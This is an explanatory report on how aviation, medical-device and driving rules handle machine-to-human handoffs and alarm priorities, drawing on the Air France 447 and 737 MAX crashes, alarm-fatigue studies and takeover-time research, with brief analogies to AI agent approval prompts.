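The notice also links the Nagoya crash to an NTSB recommendation about autopilot failures too gradual for the crew to feel. This must be a mistake, since the recommendation's number dates it to 1992, before the crash. The recommendation more likely came from a December 1991 incident involving an Evergreen 747 over Ontario. That incident is on the working group's list of 11 accidents and incidents that the new rule might have prevented or made less serious. The group called the list "a very subjective assessment".

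The FAA's economic case was tentative as well. It calculated that the rule's benefits would cover its costs if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, and conceded that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents. FlightGlobal reported that makers of large airliners had already upgraded their systems voluntarily, which left business jets still to be upgraded. Business jets had had no crashes of this kind, but the FAA counted four incidents that "could just as easily have been accidents".

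### Ranking alerts by how soon the crew must act

A cockpit can produce dozens of different alerts, and § 25.1322 ranks them all. The current version, reproduced in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011 and replaced a 1977 rule that covered only coloured lights.

| Rank | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour | Example from the autopilot rules |
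|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | The autopilot disengages |
| Caution | Immediately | Subsequently | Amber or yellow | Autothrust disengages |
| Advisory | No urgency stated | Possibly, later | Any except red or green | One of several autopilots drops out and the crew need only be aware |

The rule ranks alerts by how urgently somebody must act, but it does not specify a number of seconds for any rank. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Every alert must help the crew identify the problem and work out what to do, if anything. It must remain intelligible when several alerts arrive together, and it must disappear once the problem has gone.

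Paragraph (d) requires designs that minimise false and nuisance alerts. If the alerting system fails and keeps sounding, pilots must be able to silence it. But the control must not be so easy to reach that they could use it by "habitual reflexive action", and the cockpit must clearly indicate when the alert is off. People who design approval prompts for AI agents face the same problem, and a one-key "approve all" setting is the kind of control this rule is meant to prevent.

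### How slowly may a pilot react?

The circular puts numbers on the "reasonable period of time" in § 25.1329(g). To show that an autopilot failure is survivable, the manufacturer introduces the failure in flight or in a simulator and has a pilot recover from it. A test pilot who expects the failure could react almost instantly, so the circular adds a delay. The pilot first has to notice the failure, which should normally take at least a second if it is sudden, and must then wait a set time before acting.

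| Phase of flight | Time to notice a sudden failure | Further delay | Total before recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | At least 1 s | 3 s | At least 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | At least 1 s | 1 s | At least 2 s |
| Approach | At least 1 s | 1 s | At least 2 s |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | At least 1 s | None | At least 1 s |

The delay depends on how attentive the pilot is likely to be. In cruise, the pilot may be looking at a chart, but on approach the circular assumes that the pilot is monitoring carefully and will respond quickly. It allows no further delay when the pilot is steering by hand through the autopilot, because the pilot is already at the controls.

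After the delay, the pilot must be able to return the aircraft to normal flight without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force. The aircraft must therefore remain recoverable after about four seconds in which nobody acts. The car's waiting time also places a duty on the machine, but the autopilot doesn't have to keep working during those seconds, and in these tests it may even be causing the problem.

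No fixed number of seconds works for gradual failures, because the pilot's response time is counted only from when the pilot notices the failure. The circular lets manufacturers assume that an altitude alert will reveal a slow drift up or down in cruise. But a slow roll may go unnoticed "for a significant period of time" unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank.

An aircraft near the ground has little height to lose during a delay. At 140 knots on a three-degree approach, it descends about 12 feet a second, so a two-second delay takes 25 feet even if the failure hasn't pushed the nose down. At 80 feet it is six or seven seconds from the runway. Under the circular, the manufacturer works out how far the worst failure would take the aircraft off its path and uses that to set a minimum height for using the autopilot. For landings in poor visibility, when pilots may have to leave the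 autopilot on for longer, the circular describes using several autopilots at once, so that the failure of one has little or no effect on the flight path. Aviation therefore sometimes relies on the machine to carry on, but it does so through redundancy in particular phases of flight and has no general waiting time.

### Flight 447: a warning and four minutes

The autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected at once when the airspeed readings became inconsistent. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, predates the 2006 rule, but the rule still allows an autopilot to disconnect this way.

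The crew appeared to have ample margin for a handoff. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, and a pilot claimed the controls immediately, well within the circular's four seconds. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, but two copilots were at the controls. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain returned a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already in the stall that lasted until it hit the sea.

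Most of the causes the BEA listed were failures to understand the situation. The crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The pilot who was not flying noticed the deviation late, and the one who was flying didn't correct it enough. Neither recognised that the aircraft was approaching a stall, and the crew never diagnosed the stall itself. The disconnect warning could not help with any of this, because it signals that the pilots now have to fly but not why. According to the NTSB's later summary of the BEA's findings, the failure messages that followed did not let the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases.

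Another ten seconds of automatic flight with the same confusing messages might well have changed nothing. The crew had more than four minutes, 26 times the car's waiting time, and never worked out what was wrong. An autopilot designed to rely on airspeed also can't simply go on as before once it has lost its airspeed readings. But the readings disagreed only temporarily, so a system that kept the nose and the engine power where they were might have carried the aircraft through until they recovered, or at least given the copilots time to look at their instruments before touching anything.

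### The 737 MAX: when three seconds became a prediction

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested the reaction times. The pilots were already flying by hand when the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) began pushing the nose down, so these were not autopilot disconnections.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measured this angle at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. Two other switches cut off the electric trim altogether.

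Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise it, trim against it immediately and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

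ThePrint gives the timing as one second to recognise the failure and three more to react, which matches the autopilot circular's allowance for cruise. The observed times were longer. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that the crew of flight 610 and the crew who had flown the same aircraft the evening before each took about eight seconds to respond. According to ThePrint, the earlier crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and halt MCAS, and the crew who crashed never did. On the Ethiopian flight, according to the NTSB, the first unwanted movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. His input only partly reversed the movement.

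A few seconds matter because the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, and the first movement on flight 610 lasted ten seconds. If the stabiliser moved the full 2.5 degrees at a steady rate, it had moved one degree after four seconds and two after eight.

The Indonesian investigators, in a passage that AirInsight quotes, found the crews' longer response "understandable", because the pilots first pulled on the control column to hold the nose up, and only then reached for the trim. They also had to attend to several alerts. The faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as well as messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement without any of these alerts, so the test pilots had only one problem to solve. The crews had to deal with several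 at once, with no indication that they had a single cause.

Accounts differ on how much movement Boeing tested. The NTSB understood from Boeing that the simulator sessions had included MCAS moving to its maximum authority, but the Indonesian investigators found that no test had covered the full 2.5 degrees.

The assumption about reaction time also shaped the aircraft's design. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classed the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how much protection a system needs, so the assumption lowered the protection required. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a more serious classification would have triggered a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the flaws.

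The three-second figure had also changed meaning. In the autopilot circular, it is the minimum time a test pilot must wait before recovering, but Boeing's assessment used it as a prediction that airline crews would respond correctly within that time. Passing a test with a three-second delay shows that an aircraft tolerates that delay. It does not show whether the aircraft would tolerate eight seconds or whether real pilots need that long. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions, though consistent with industry guidelines, "turned out to be incorrect".

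### What changed after the crashes

The first remedy was to give pilots more instructions, but this did not prevent a second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an emergency revision of the flight manual. It described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed those switches, and the recorded data suggest they then used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the data indicate that the electric trim was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

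In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which fall into three groups:

- **Existing safety assessments (three recommendations).** Wherever Boeing had assumed an immediate and correct response to an unwanted control movement on the MAX, it should consider the effect of every alert that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should require the same for other airliners and notify foreign regulators.
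- **Future assumptions (two).** The FAA should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and then write them into its regulations and guidance. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing methods wanting in 2002.
- **Diagnosis (two).** The FAA should set standards for tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first when many alerts arrive together, and then require airliners to have them.

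The Indonesian KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) repeated the concern about reaction times. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators wanted a redesign that would suit "a larger population of flight-rated pilots", not only the most capable ones.

According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, Boeing changed MCAS so that it works only if both sensors agree. It activates only once in response to false data, and a pilot can always counter it with the control column. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after requiring new software and extra pilot training.

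Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. It directed the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes account for realistic pilot response times. It also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after the end of 2022 unless the aircraft had an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew to prioritise. Congress relaxed this rule in December 2022 for the remaining versions of the MAX, but required additional safety features across the MAX fleet.

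The June 2026 eCFR text lists no amendment to the autopilot rule since 2006, and paragraph (g) still relies on a "reasonable period of time".

### When an immediate handoff is tolerable

An autopilot can disconnect at once because two trained pilots are normally at the controls, and one can fly while the other works out what has happened. In cruise they also have time, since the aircraft is several miles up and, if it is working properly and balanced, doesn't immediately fall when nobody is steering. The limits on jolts are meant to keep the aircraft roughly balanced at the handoff.

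Each of these protections can fail on its own. Near the ground there is no height to spare, so the rules compensate with minimum heights and redundant autopilots. Ice can hide a growing imbalance, so the circular calls for an alert before the autopilot disengages. There is no comparable safeguard for a crew who have the time and the controls but don't understand the problem. For example, the two pilots of Flight 447 had 35,000 feet of altitude, and the MAX crews had their hands on the controls from the start.

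An AI agent's user usually has no copilot and no simulator training. But the user may have time to respond, as a pilot at altitude does, because many office tasks can pause for an hour without harm. An abrupt stop hardly matters in those cases, but it matters a great deal if the agent has moved only some of a company's customer records to a new database. The limit on significant transients would carry over quite naturally. An agent could stop without notice only if an ordinary user, with ordinary skill and attention, could safely deal with whatever it left behind.

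## How must a medical device call for help, and what happens when it calls too often?

Unlike an airline pilot, who sits within reach of the controls, a hospital nurse may be looking after several patients, each attached to several machines, and may be in another room when an alarm sounds. Medical alarm rules therefore deal with two problems that hardly arise in a cockpit, which are how much of a busy person's attention an alarm deserves and how to tell whether anyone is responding.

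The main document is IEC 60601-1-8, a technical standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in Geneva. The first edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2003), cites surveys in which hospital staff complained of alarms that were loud, hard to trace and often false. It covers how an alarm has to work once a manufacturer has chosen to include one, but not which devices need one. A second edition followed in 2006, with amendments in 2012 and 2020.

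### Severity and speed of onset

Cockpit alerts are ranked by how soon the crew must act. Under the medical standard, that urgency depends on how bad the harm would be and how soon it would begin. The current grid for combining these two factors comes from IEC's *Amendment 1* (2012), and the 2020 amendment did not change it.

| If nobody responds, the result could be | Priority if onset is immediate | Priority if onset is prompt | Priority if onset is delayed |
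|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | High | High | Medium |
| Injury that can be reversed | High | Medium | Low |
| Discomfort, or a minor injury that can be reversed | Medium | Low | Low, or just an information signal, or no alarm |

Onset is when the injury occurs, which may be well before anyone can see it. The amendment defines the three speeds by whether a person would have time to intervene and gives no figures in seconds. The standard's guidance adds rough times and examples, reprinted in *Subclause 6.1.2* on the standards website Har-el.

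| Onset | Definition | Rough time to harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Usually too little time for a person to correct the problem | Seconds to several minutes | The heart stops; a heart-lung machine fails |
| Prompt | Usually enough time for a person to correct it | Several to many minutes | Many abnormal heart rhythms; high or low blood pressure |
| Delayed | Longer than "prompt", with no stated limit | Many minutes to hours | A pump supplying maintenance fluids fails; a feeding pump fails |

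The first column assigns the loudest alarm to harm that, by definition, a person usually can't prevent in time. A footnote to the grid partly addresses this problem by stating that, where practicable, a machine that treats patients should have automatic mechanisms to stop it from causing immediate death or irreversible injury. The car regulation similarly leaves the machine to handle anything that needs a response within seconds.

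Under the grid, a kinked tube in an infusion pump gets a low-priority alarm if the pump is supplying maintenance fluids, because the harm is delayed and probably reversible. The same fault gets a high-priority alarm if the pump is delivering the blood-pressure drug. A pump with no record of which drug it holds therefore cannot rank its alarm correctly.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should give each alarm the lowest priority that their risk analysis allows, reserving high priority for the few problems that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes. Many types of equipment will need no high-priority alarm.

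According to the guidance, an alarm's priority only suggests how fast to respond, and the actual speed depends on the clinician's assessment. The priority places no duty on the clinician, so a nurse who ignores a high-priority alarm because another patient is in more danger has not breached the standard, although hospital policy and professional rules still apply.

Each priority has its own signals. In the 2003 edition, a high-priority alarm had a fast-flashing red light and a burst of ten sound pulses. A medium-priority alarm had a slower-flashing yellow light and three pulses, and a low-priority alarm had a steady light and one or two pulses, or none. According to the 2012 amendment, a low-priority alarm may stay silent because staff are expected to check the equipment at intervals anyway. If they don't, the alarm should move up to medium or high priority, and it may also get louder.

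### Interrupt, replan or plan

IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020) connects each alarm priority to the clinician's current work. High priority means interrupting that work, medium priority means replanning it, and low priority means planning for something later. For example, a nurse halfway through changing a dressing has reason to leave it unfinished for a high-priority alarm. After a medium-priority alarm, the nurse might finish the dressing and then skip the next job, and a low-priority alarm can go on the list for the next round.

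The amendment calls an alarm "clinically nonactionable" if a panel of experts would agree that nobody needs to act within the time its priority implies. An alarm that calls for a nurse to respond immediately is therefore nonactionable if the problem it reports is real but can wait until the afternoon. O'Brien (2018), discussing the draft amendment in *When Is an Alarm Not an Alarm?*, hoped that the new definitions would lead manufacturers to assign priorities more carefully.

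The amendment also defines a "nuisance alarm signal", whose harm outweighs the benefit of the action it prompts, and an "alarm flood", in which staff receive more signals than they can manage. Alarm fatigue is desensitisation caused by frequent signals, and a person who has it may respond late, badly or not at all.

Some messages shouldn't be alarms. A reminder to draw the next blood sample, or a notice that a battery will need replacing in a day, is an "advisory", and manufacturers must design its signal so that staff don't confuse it with an alarm. But a laboratory result that needs immediate action counts as an alarm condition, even though it arrives in much the same way as a routine result.

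### Silencing an alarm and taking responsibility for it

Someone who silences an alarm may not intend to deal with the cause. Before 2020, the standard defined only silencing. Amendment 2 added three more states that record whether anyone has taken responsibility for the problem.

| State | What brings it about | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | A person silences the alarm | The sound stops until the problem ends or a set time passes |
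| Responsibility accepted | A person takes ownership of the problem | Somebody has undertaken to deal with it; the system may also silence the alarm |
| Responsibility rejected | A person declines ownership | The system can escalate the alarm or send it to somebody else |
| Responsibility undefined | Neither answer arrives within a specified period | The system registers that nobody is responding |

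Silencing affects only the alarms sounding at that moment, so a new problem still produces a new sound. The amendment does not set the length of the period after which responsibility becomes undefined. It also allows the system to redirect an alarm but does not require it to.

These states matter most when the alarm travels over a network. Under the amendment, every component of a *distributed alarm system* must confirm that the next one has received the alarm. If a link fails, the system must raise a separate technical alarm at the relevant receivers. A *distributed information system* does not guarantee delivery. If a remote receiver in such a system can't meet the stricter requirement, it must carry a warning that staff should not rely on it for alarms. The amendment gives a one-way pager as an example.

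Guaranteed delivery means only that the message reached a device, which could be in a locker. A third type of system therefore adds human confirmation. Its receivers must let staff accept or reject responsibility, display their answer, and let them change it while the problem lasts.

If a patient's oxygen level falls while the assigned nurse is inserting a line into another patient, the nurse can press "reject" on the handset that receives the alarm, and the system can then pass the alarm to a colleague. If the nurse can't reach the handset, the state becomes "undefined" after the set period, and a well-configured system would treat this as a rejection. A car with a single driver has no second person to fall back on. An approval prompt from an AI agent usually has one button that both clears the message and makes whoever clicks it responsible for the decision.

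The record-keeping rules are weaker than in the car regulation. A device doesn't need an alarm log. If it has one for staff, the log must record every high- and medium-priority alarm and when it occurred. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, recording whether anyone accepted responsibility. So a hospital whose equipment meets the standard may still be unable to find out who answered an alarm.

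The drafting committee recommended that countries wait at least three years before making the 2020 amendment mandatory, to give manufacturers time to adapt. It was planning a third edition for after 2024.

### Devices that keep treating the patient

An alarm is a poor safeguard if the patient is asleep and alone, which is normal every night for people with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin dosing. In these systems, a sensor measures glucose, software calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little can lead over several hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so the pump cannot safely stay off for long.

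A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers *physiologic closed-loop controllers*, devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. According to the abstract of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), the standard sets requirements for analysing, designing and testing various types of controller, including neural networks. It regulates the development process and leaves manufacturers to work out how each device should respond to a failed sensor, because it covers many treatments and an insulin pump needs a different response from a ventilator. When the controller needs a person, the alarm standard's grid and escalation rules apply.

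US law is more specific about insulin-dosing software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, created a category for this software when it authorised Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ in December 2019. It published the rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The rule consists of "special controls", binding conditions for one type of device. A product that doesn't meet them falls into the FDA's strictest class and needs full premarket approval.

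Several of the conditions concern lost or faulty data. The manufacturer must document measures that keep the therapy safe when communication with the sensor or pump is interrupted, lost or restored. Its tests must show that the system correctly handles and logs critical events during the gap, such as a blocked pump. The controller must also keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified range. The rule doesn't prescribe a dose or a time limit for these situations, and the FDA judges whether each manufacturer's solution is appropriate.

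The rule has no clause on users who fail to respond to an alarm. It requires a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely, a training plan, and a record of alarms and acknowledgements. An unanswered alarm is therefore recorded, but the rule requires no next step. This gap is smaller than it seems because the controller must keep the therapy safe during a communication failure whether or not the user answers.

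Insulet's Omnipod 5, for example, falls back to a routine that a person approved earlier when it stops receiving sensor data, and it needs nobody's attention to do so. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, its software calculates a dose every five minutes. If it has received no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode, in which the user receives no more than the background dose programmed in advance. Full automation resumes by itself once a valid reading arrives.

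Insulet tested the system on 240 people aged 6 to 70 for about three months. Among the children, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 52.5% to 68.0%, or by nearly four hours a day. Between midnight and 6 a.m., when most of them were presumably asleep, the share rose more, from 55.3% to 78.1%. The trial had no separate control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received.

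Three participants had severe episodes of low glucose, which the FDA summary does not attribute to the automated dosing, and one developed ketoacidosis after a suspected failure of the infusion site, where insulin enters the body. Software can't replace a failed infusion site, so a person still has to notice this kind of problem. The summary warns against using the system without hearing or vision good enough to recognise its alerts.

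One component can detect a problem while another raises the alarm. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software, cleared in February 2026 under the same rule, covers an algorithm with no user interface. Any alert reaches the user through a separate pump or a phone app, which is one reason the rule covers communication in such detail.

### How often the alarms are wrong

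*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known count of hospital alarms. The study recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at one US hospital for 31 days. The monitors covered 77 beds and 461 patients, and produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 382,000 were audible, which is 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

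Experts then reviewed 12,671 alarms for serious heart rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. The alarms came from one hospital using one manufacturer's monitors, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But a high proportion of false alarms is to be expected when an event is rare, even with a very good detector. Suppose a dangerous rhythm is present in one check out of 1,000, and a monitor detects 99% of real cases but also sounds an alarm in 1% of checks without one. A thousand checks then produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so about 91% of the alarms are false. The emergencies at the top of the grid tend to be the rarest, so their alarms are especially likely to be false.

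Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. No action was needed for 87.1% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0% of those on an ordinary ward. Response times were longer when the same patient had set off more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, increasing across all three groups studied: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and at least 80.

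This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but also with a reasonable judgment that the next alarm is probably false. A nurse who has checked a restless child's loose sensor six times has good reason to walk more slowly the seventh time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found a similar pattern in laboratory experiments, where most people responded to an alarm about as often as it had proved true. Responding this way is sensible on average but dangerous when the alarm is real.

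*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), a larger study by Bonafide's group, covered 11,745 alarms from 100 children on a ward. Fifty of the alarms were actionable. The typical response took 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment. This time the researchers found no link between a nurse's response time and the number of nonactionable alarms that nurse had faced in the previous two hours. Nurses did slow down by about 15% with each hour of the shift. They responded faster if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, which again suggests that they were judging how far to trust each monitor.

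So the evidence that staff ignore many alarms is much stronger than the evidence that a recent burst of false alarms slows their next response. Both studies were observational and took place in children's hospitals, where movement sets off many alarms.

Incident reports show that patients can be at risk even when an alarm sounds. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, a 2025 study of alarm sounds, cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near-misses involving patient monitors and other equipment alarms. The alarm had sounded in about 40% of them. This figure does not measure how often staff miss alarms, because nobody files a report when an alarm works.

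Comparing percentages between studies is also risky because researchers define an actionable alarm differently. Under the 2020 amendment, assessing the patient or correcting a badly set alarm limit can count as action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, a 2025 study that labels alarms from hospital records, adapts the definition and excludes both. A smaller share of the same ward's alarms would therefore count as actionable under the study's definition.

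### Attempts to reduce the number

Hospitals can sharply reduce the number of alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) reported an 89% fall in audible alarms on one cardiology unit in Boston after staff changed the default settings. The new settings removed many alarms that used to switch themselves off before anyone came. But the study only compared a single unit before and after the change, so it can't rule out other causes, and fewer alarms don't necessarily make patients safer.

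A randomised trial reported in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2018) had less success. It assigned some units of a children's hospital to discuss the patients with the most alarms at a daily safety meeting. Those patients' alarms fell, but the meetings did not significantly reduce the units' overall alarm rate.

Paine and colleagues' *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions to Reduce Alarm Frequency* (2016) covered 24 observational studies and eight studies of interventions. The proportion of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%. The reviewers considered three interventions promising but unproven: wider alarm limits, short delays before an alarm sounds, and fresh or disposable electrodes and wires. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias.

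Recent guidance puts more weight on how hospitals organise the work. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, a 2025 summary for anaesthesia staff, recommends monitoring noise, adjusting workloads, and having an interdisciplinary team assess alarm risks. According to the 2025 study of alarm sounds, thorough daily equipment checks can prevent many technical alarms, such as those from a detached electrode, but high-priority alarms about the patient's condition remain hard to reduce.

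US hospitals have also faced pressure from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them. In April 2013 it issued a warning based on 98 alarm-related events from the previous few years, 80 of which ended in death. The following January it introduced a National Patient Safety Goal, NPSG.06.01.01. Hospitals first had to make alarm management a priority and identify their most important alarms. From 2016 they also had to provide training and set policies on who could change settings or switch alarms off, and on how staff should respond. The goal set no maximum number of alarms and no response time.

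In January 2026 the Joint Commission replaced its National Patient Safety Goals for hospitals with a new set of National Performance Goals, so NPSG.06.01.01 is no longer current under that number. Some of its duties may still apply, because the reorganisation moved some old requirements elsewhere and dropped others. Anyone who wants to borrow the goal should therefore start from the current accreditation manual.

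### Do the priorities help?

The argument for ranking alarms is that staff can't treat every sound as an emergency. Bonafide's 2017 study offers some support for this. Nurses took about 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. They could evidently tell the most serious alarms apart and still responded to them quickly, even though more than 99% of alarms on the ward needed no action. The study can't show whether they responded faster because of the priority signal or because of what they knew about the patient.

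Supporters can also point to software that uses the grid. Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, describe AlertWatch, which ranks 48 possible alerts by severity and onset and sends the most serious to a particular member of the care team. They cite a 17-month study of a simpler version on a surgical ward, in which 88% of alerts were actionable. That figure and Drew's 88.8% false alarms measure different things. The current version also smooths its data to remove brief errors, which may matter more than the ranking. Some of the paper's authors worked for the company that sells AlertWatch, and Colquhoun and colleagues call for further study in sicker patients.

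Critics have focused on the sounds. Until 2020 the standard used short melodies. According to *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (2025), these were hard to learn and recognise, partly because they were needlessly similar. Priority codes are of little use to people who can't tell them apart. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* (2023) describes hospital alarm sounds as generally poorly designed and adds that other noises can mask them.

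The 2020 amendment introduced "auditory icons", sounds that resemble what they stand for, and a separate sound that marks the priority. A 2025 simulation study, *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, found that people responded better to icons than to the older tones. Manufacturers can still comply by using tones that meet the amendment's technical requirements, or by validating a different technology, such as spoken alarms. Better sounds should reduce confusion, but they don't reduce the number of alarms.

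Ranking alarms can reduce the number that sound. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* (2016) describes Philips monitors that sort related alarms into chains and announce only the highest-priority one in each. But if a monitor wrongly ranks a minor alarm above a serious one, the serious one may go unannounced, so a ranking error is more dangerous than it would be if every alarm sounded.

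The ranking process probably pushes priorities upwards. Each manufacturer assesses its own device and is more likely to be blamed for an alarm that was too quiet than for one that interrupted a nurse unnecessarily. Nobody in that process has to consider what happens when ten devices from different companies are used at the same bed. The advice to choose the lowest acceptable priority favours lower rankings, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

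A deeper weakness is that the grid does not account for reliability. Two alarms that warn of the same possible death get the same priority even if one is right nine times in ten and the other once in ten. The guidance does mention accuracy as a further factor in the risk analysis. According to Har-el's *A.1 General guidance*, which reprints the standard's rationale, false and unhelpful alarms are the leading reason staff disable alarms, and many people respond by setting the limits so wide that the alarm effectively never sounds. The same rationale encourages manufacturers to test their detection software on standard databases and to report error rates in a common format. Making those reports compulsory would let hospitals compare devices before buying them, and would do more to make high-priority alarms credible than changing their sound again. Anyone who adapts the grid for AI agents will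 need the same information, because users who have seen many pointless warnings have little reason to keep reading them.

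## How long do people need, and can they stay ready?

The handoff rules for cars and aircraft depend on an estimate of how fast people respond. For the 737 MAX, the estimate was three seconds, but the crews took eight or more. Researchers have studied response times much more closely in driving than in other fields, usually by putting people in a simulator, letting them read or watch a film while the car drives itself, and then asking them to take over.

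### Moving, controlling and understanding

After a handoff request, a driver has to make a first movement (such as putting both hands on the wheel), start controlling the car effectively, and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. These steps take different lengths of time and have no fixed order. For example, people can start steering before they understand why they need to.

Studies disagree partly because they measure takeover time to different endpoints. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. An international standard defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the start of manual driving, but researchers interpret "start" in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the first conscious input, usually turning the steering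 wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

The time a driver takes to make a first movement hardly changes with the difficulty of the situation, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. It is therefore shorter than the time needed for a safe handoff, and the gap is largest when the handoff is hard. Liang and colleagues use the time to the first conscious input instead.

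That is a better measure, but a conscious input can still be wrong. The copilot of Air France flight 447 would have scored very well on it despite responding incorrectly. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) splits readiness into four parts: where the driver is looking, whether they understand what is happening, whether they intend to step in, and whether they could control the car if they did. These develop at different rates, so the first input is an incomplete sign of readiness.

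In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers travelling at 120 km/h had seven seconds before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. They made their first conscious input after 2.89 seconds on average, but their awareness of the situation was low.

### Averages and slow drivers

The best-known summary is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which pooled 520 takeover cases from earlier studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. In at least one set of conditions, then, drivers took an average of about twice the car regulation's ten seconds.

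Simulator studies by Körber and colleagues (2016), Li and colleagues (2018) and Yoon and colleagues (2019) show some of the reasons for the variation.

| Study | Driver and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Watching a video; urgent; request by display and vibration | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |
| Körber and colleagues | Younger driver with no other task; urgent; light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
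| Körber and colleagues | The same, in heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Li and colleagues | Younger driver reading; not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Li and colleagues | Older driver reading; not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

In a study by Körber and colleagues, heavy traffic added almost a second to the time younger drivers needed to take over, while a phone conversation added less than half a second. The study found no significant difference between age groups, but Li and colleagues found that older drivers were slower.

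A rule based on the mean would give many people too little time, because takeover times are typically skewed to the right. Most drivers take a few seconds, but some take much longer. If the times in the last row of the table followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 1,000 would take longer than ten seconds. If they followed a lognormal curve, a common skewed shape, with the same mean and standard deviation, about one in 80 would. The mean and standard deviation alone can't show which curve is closer, and a small experiment may include none of the slowest drivers.

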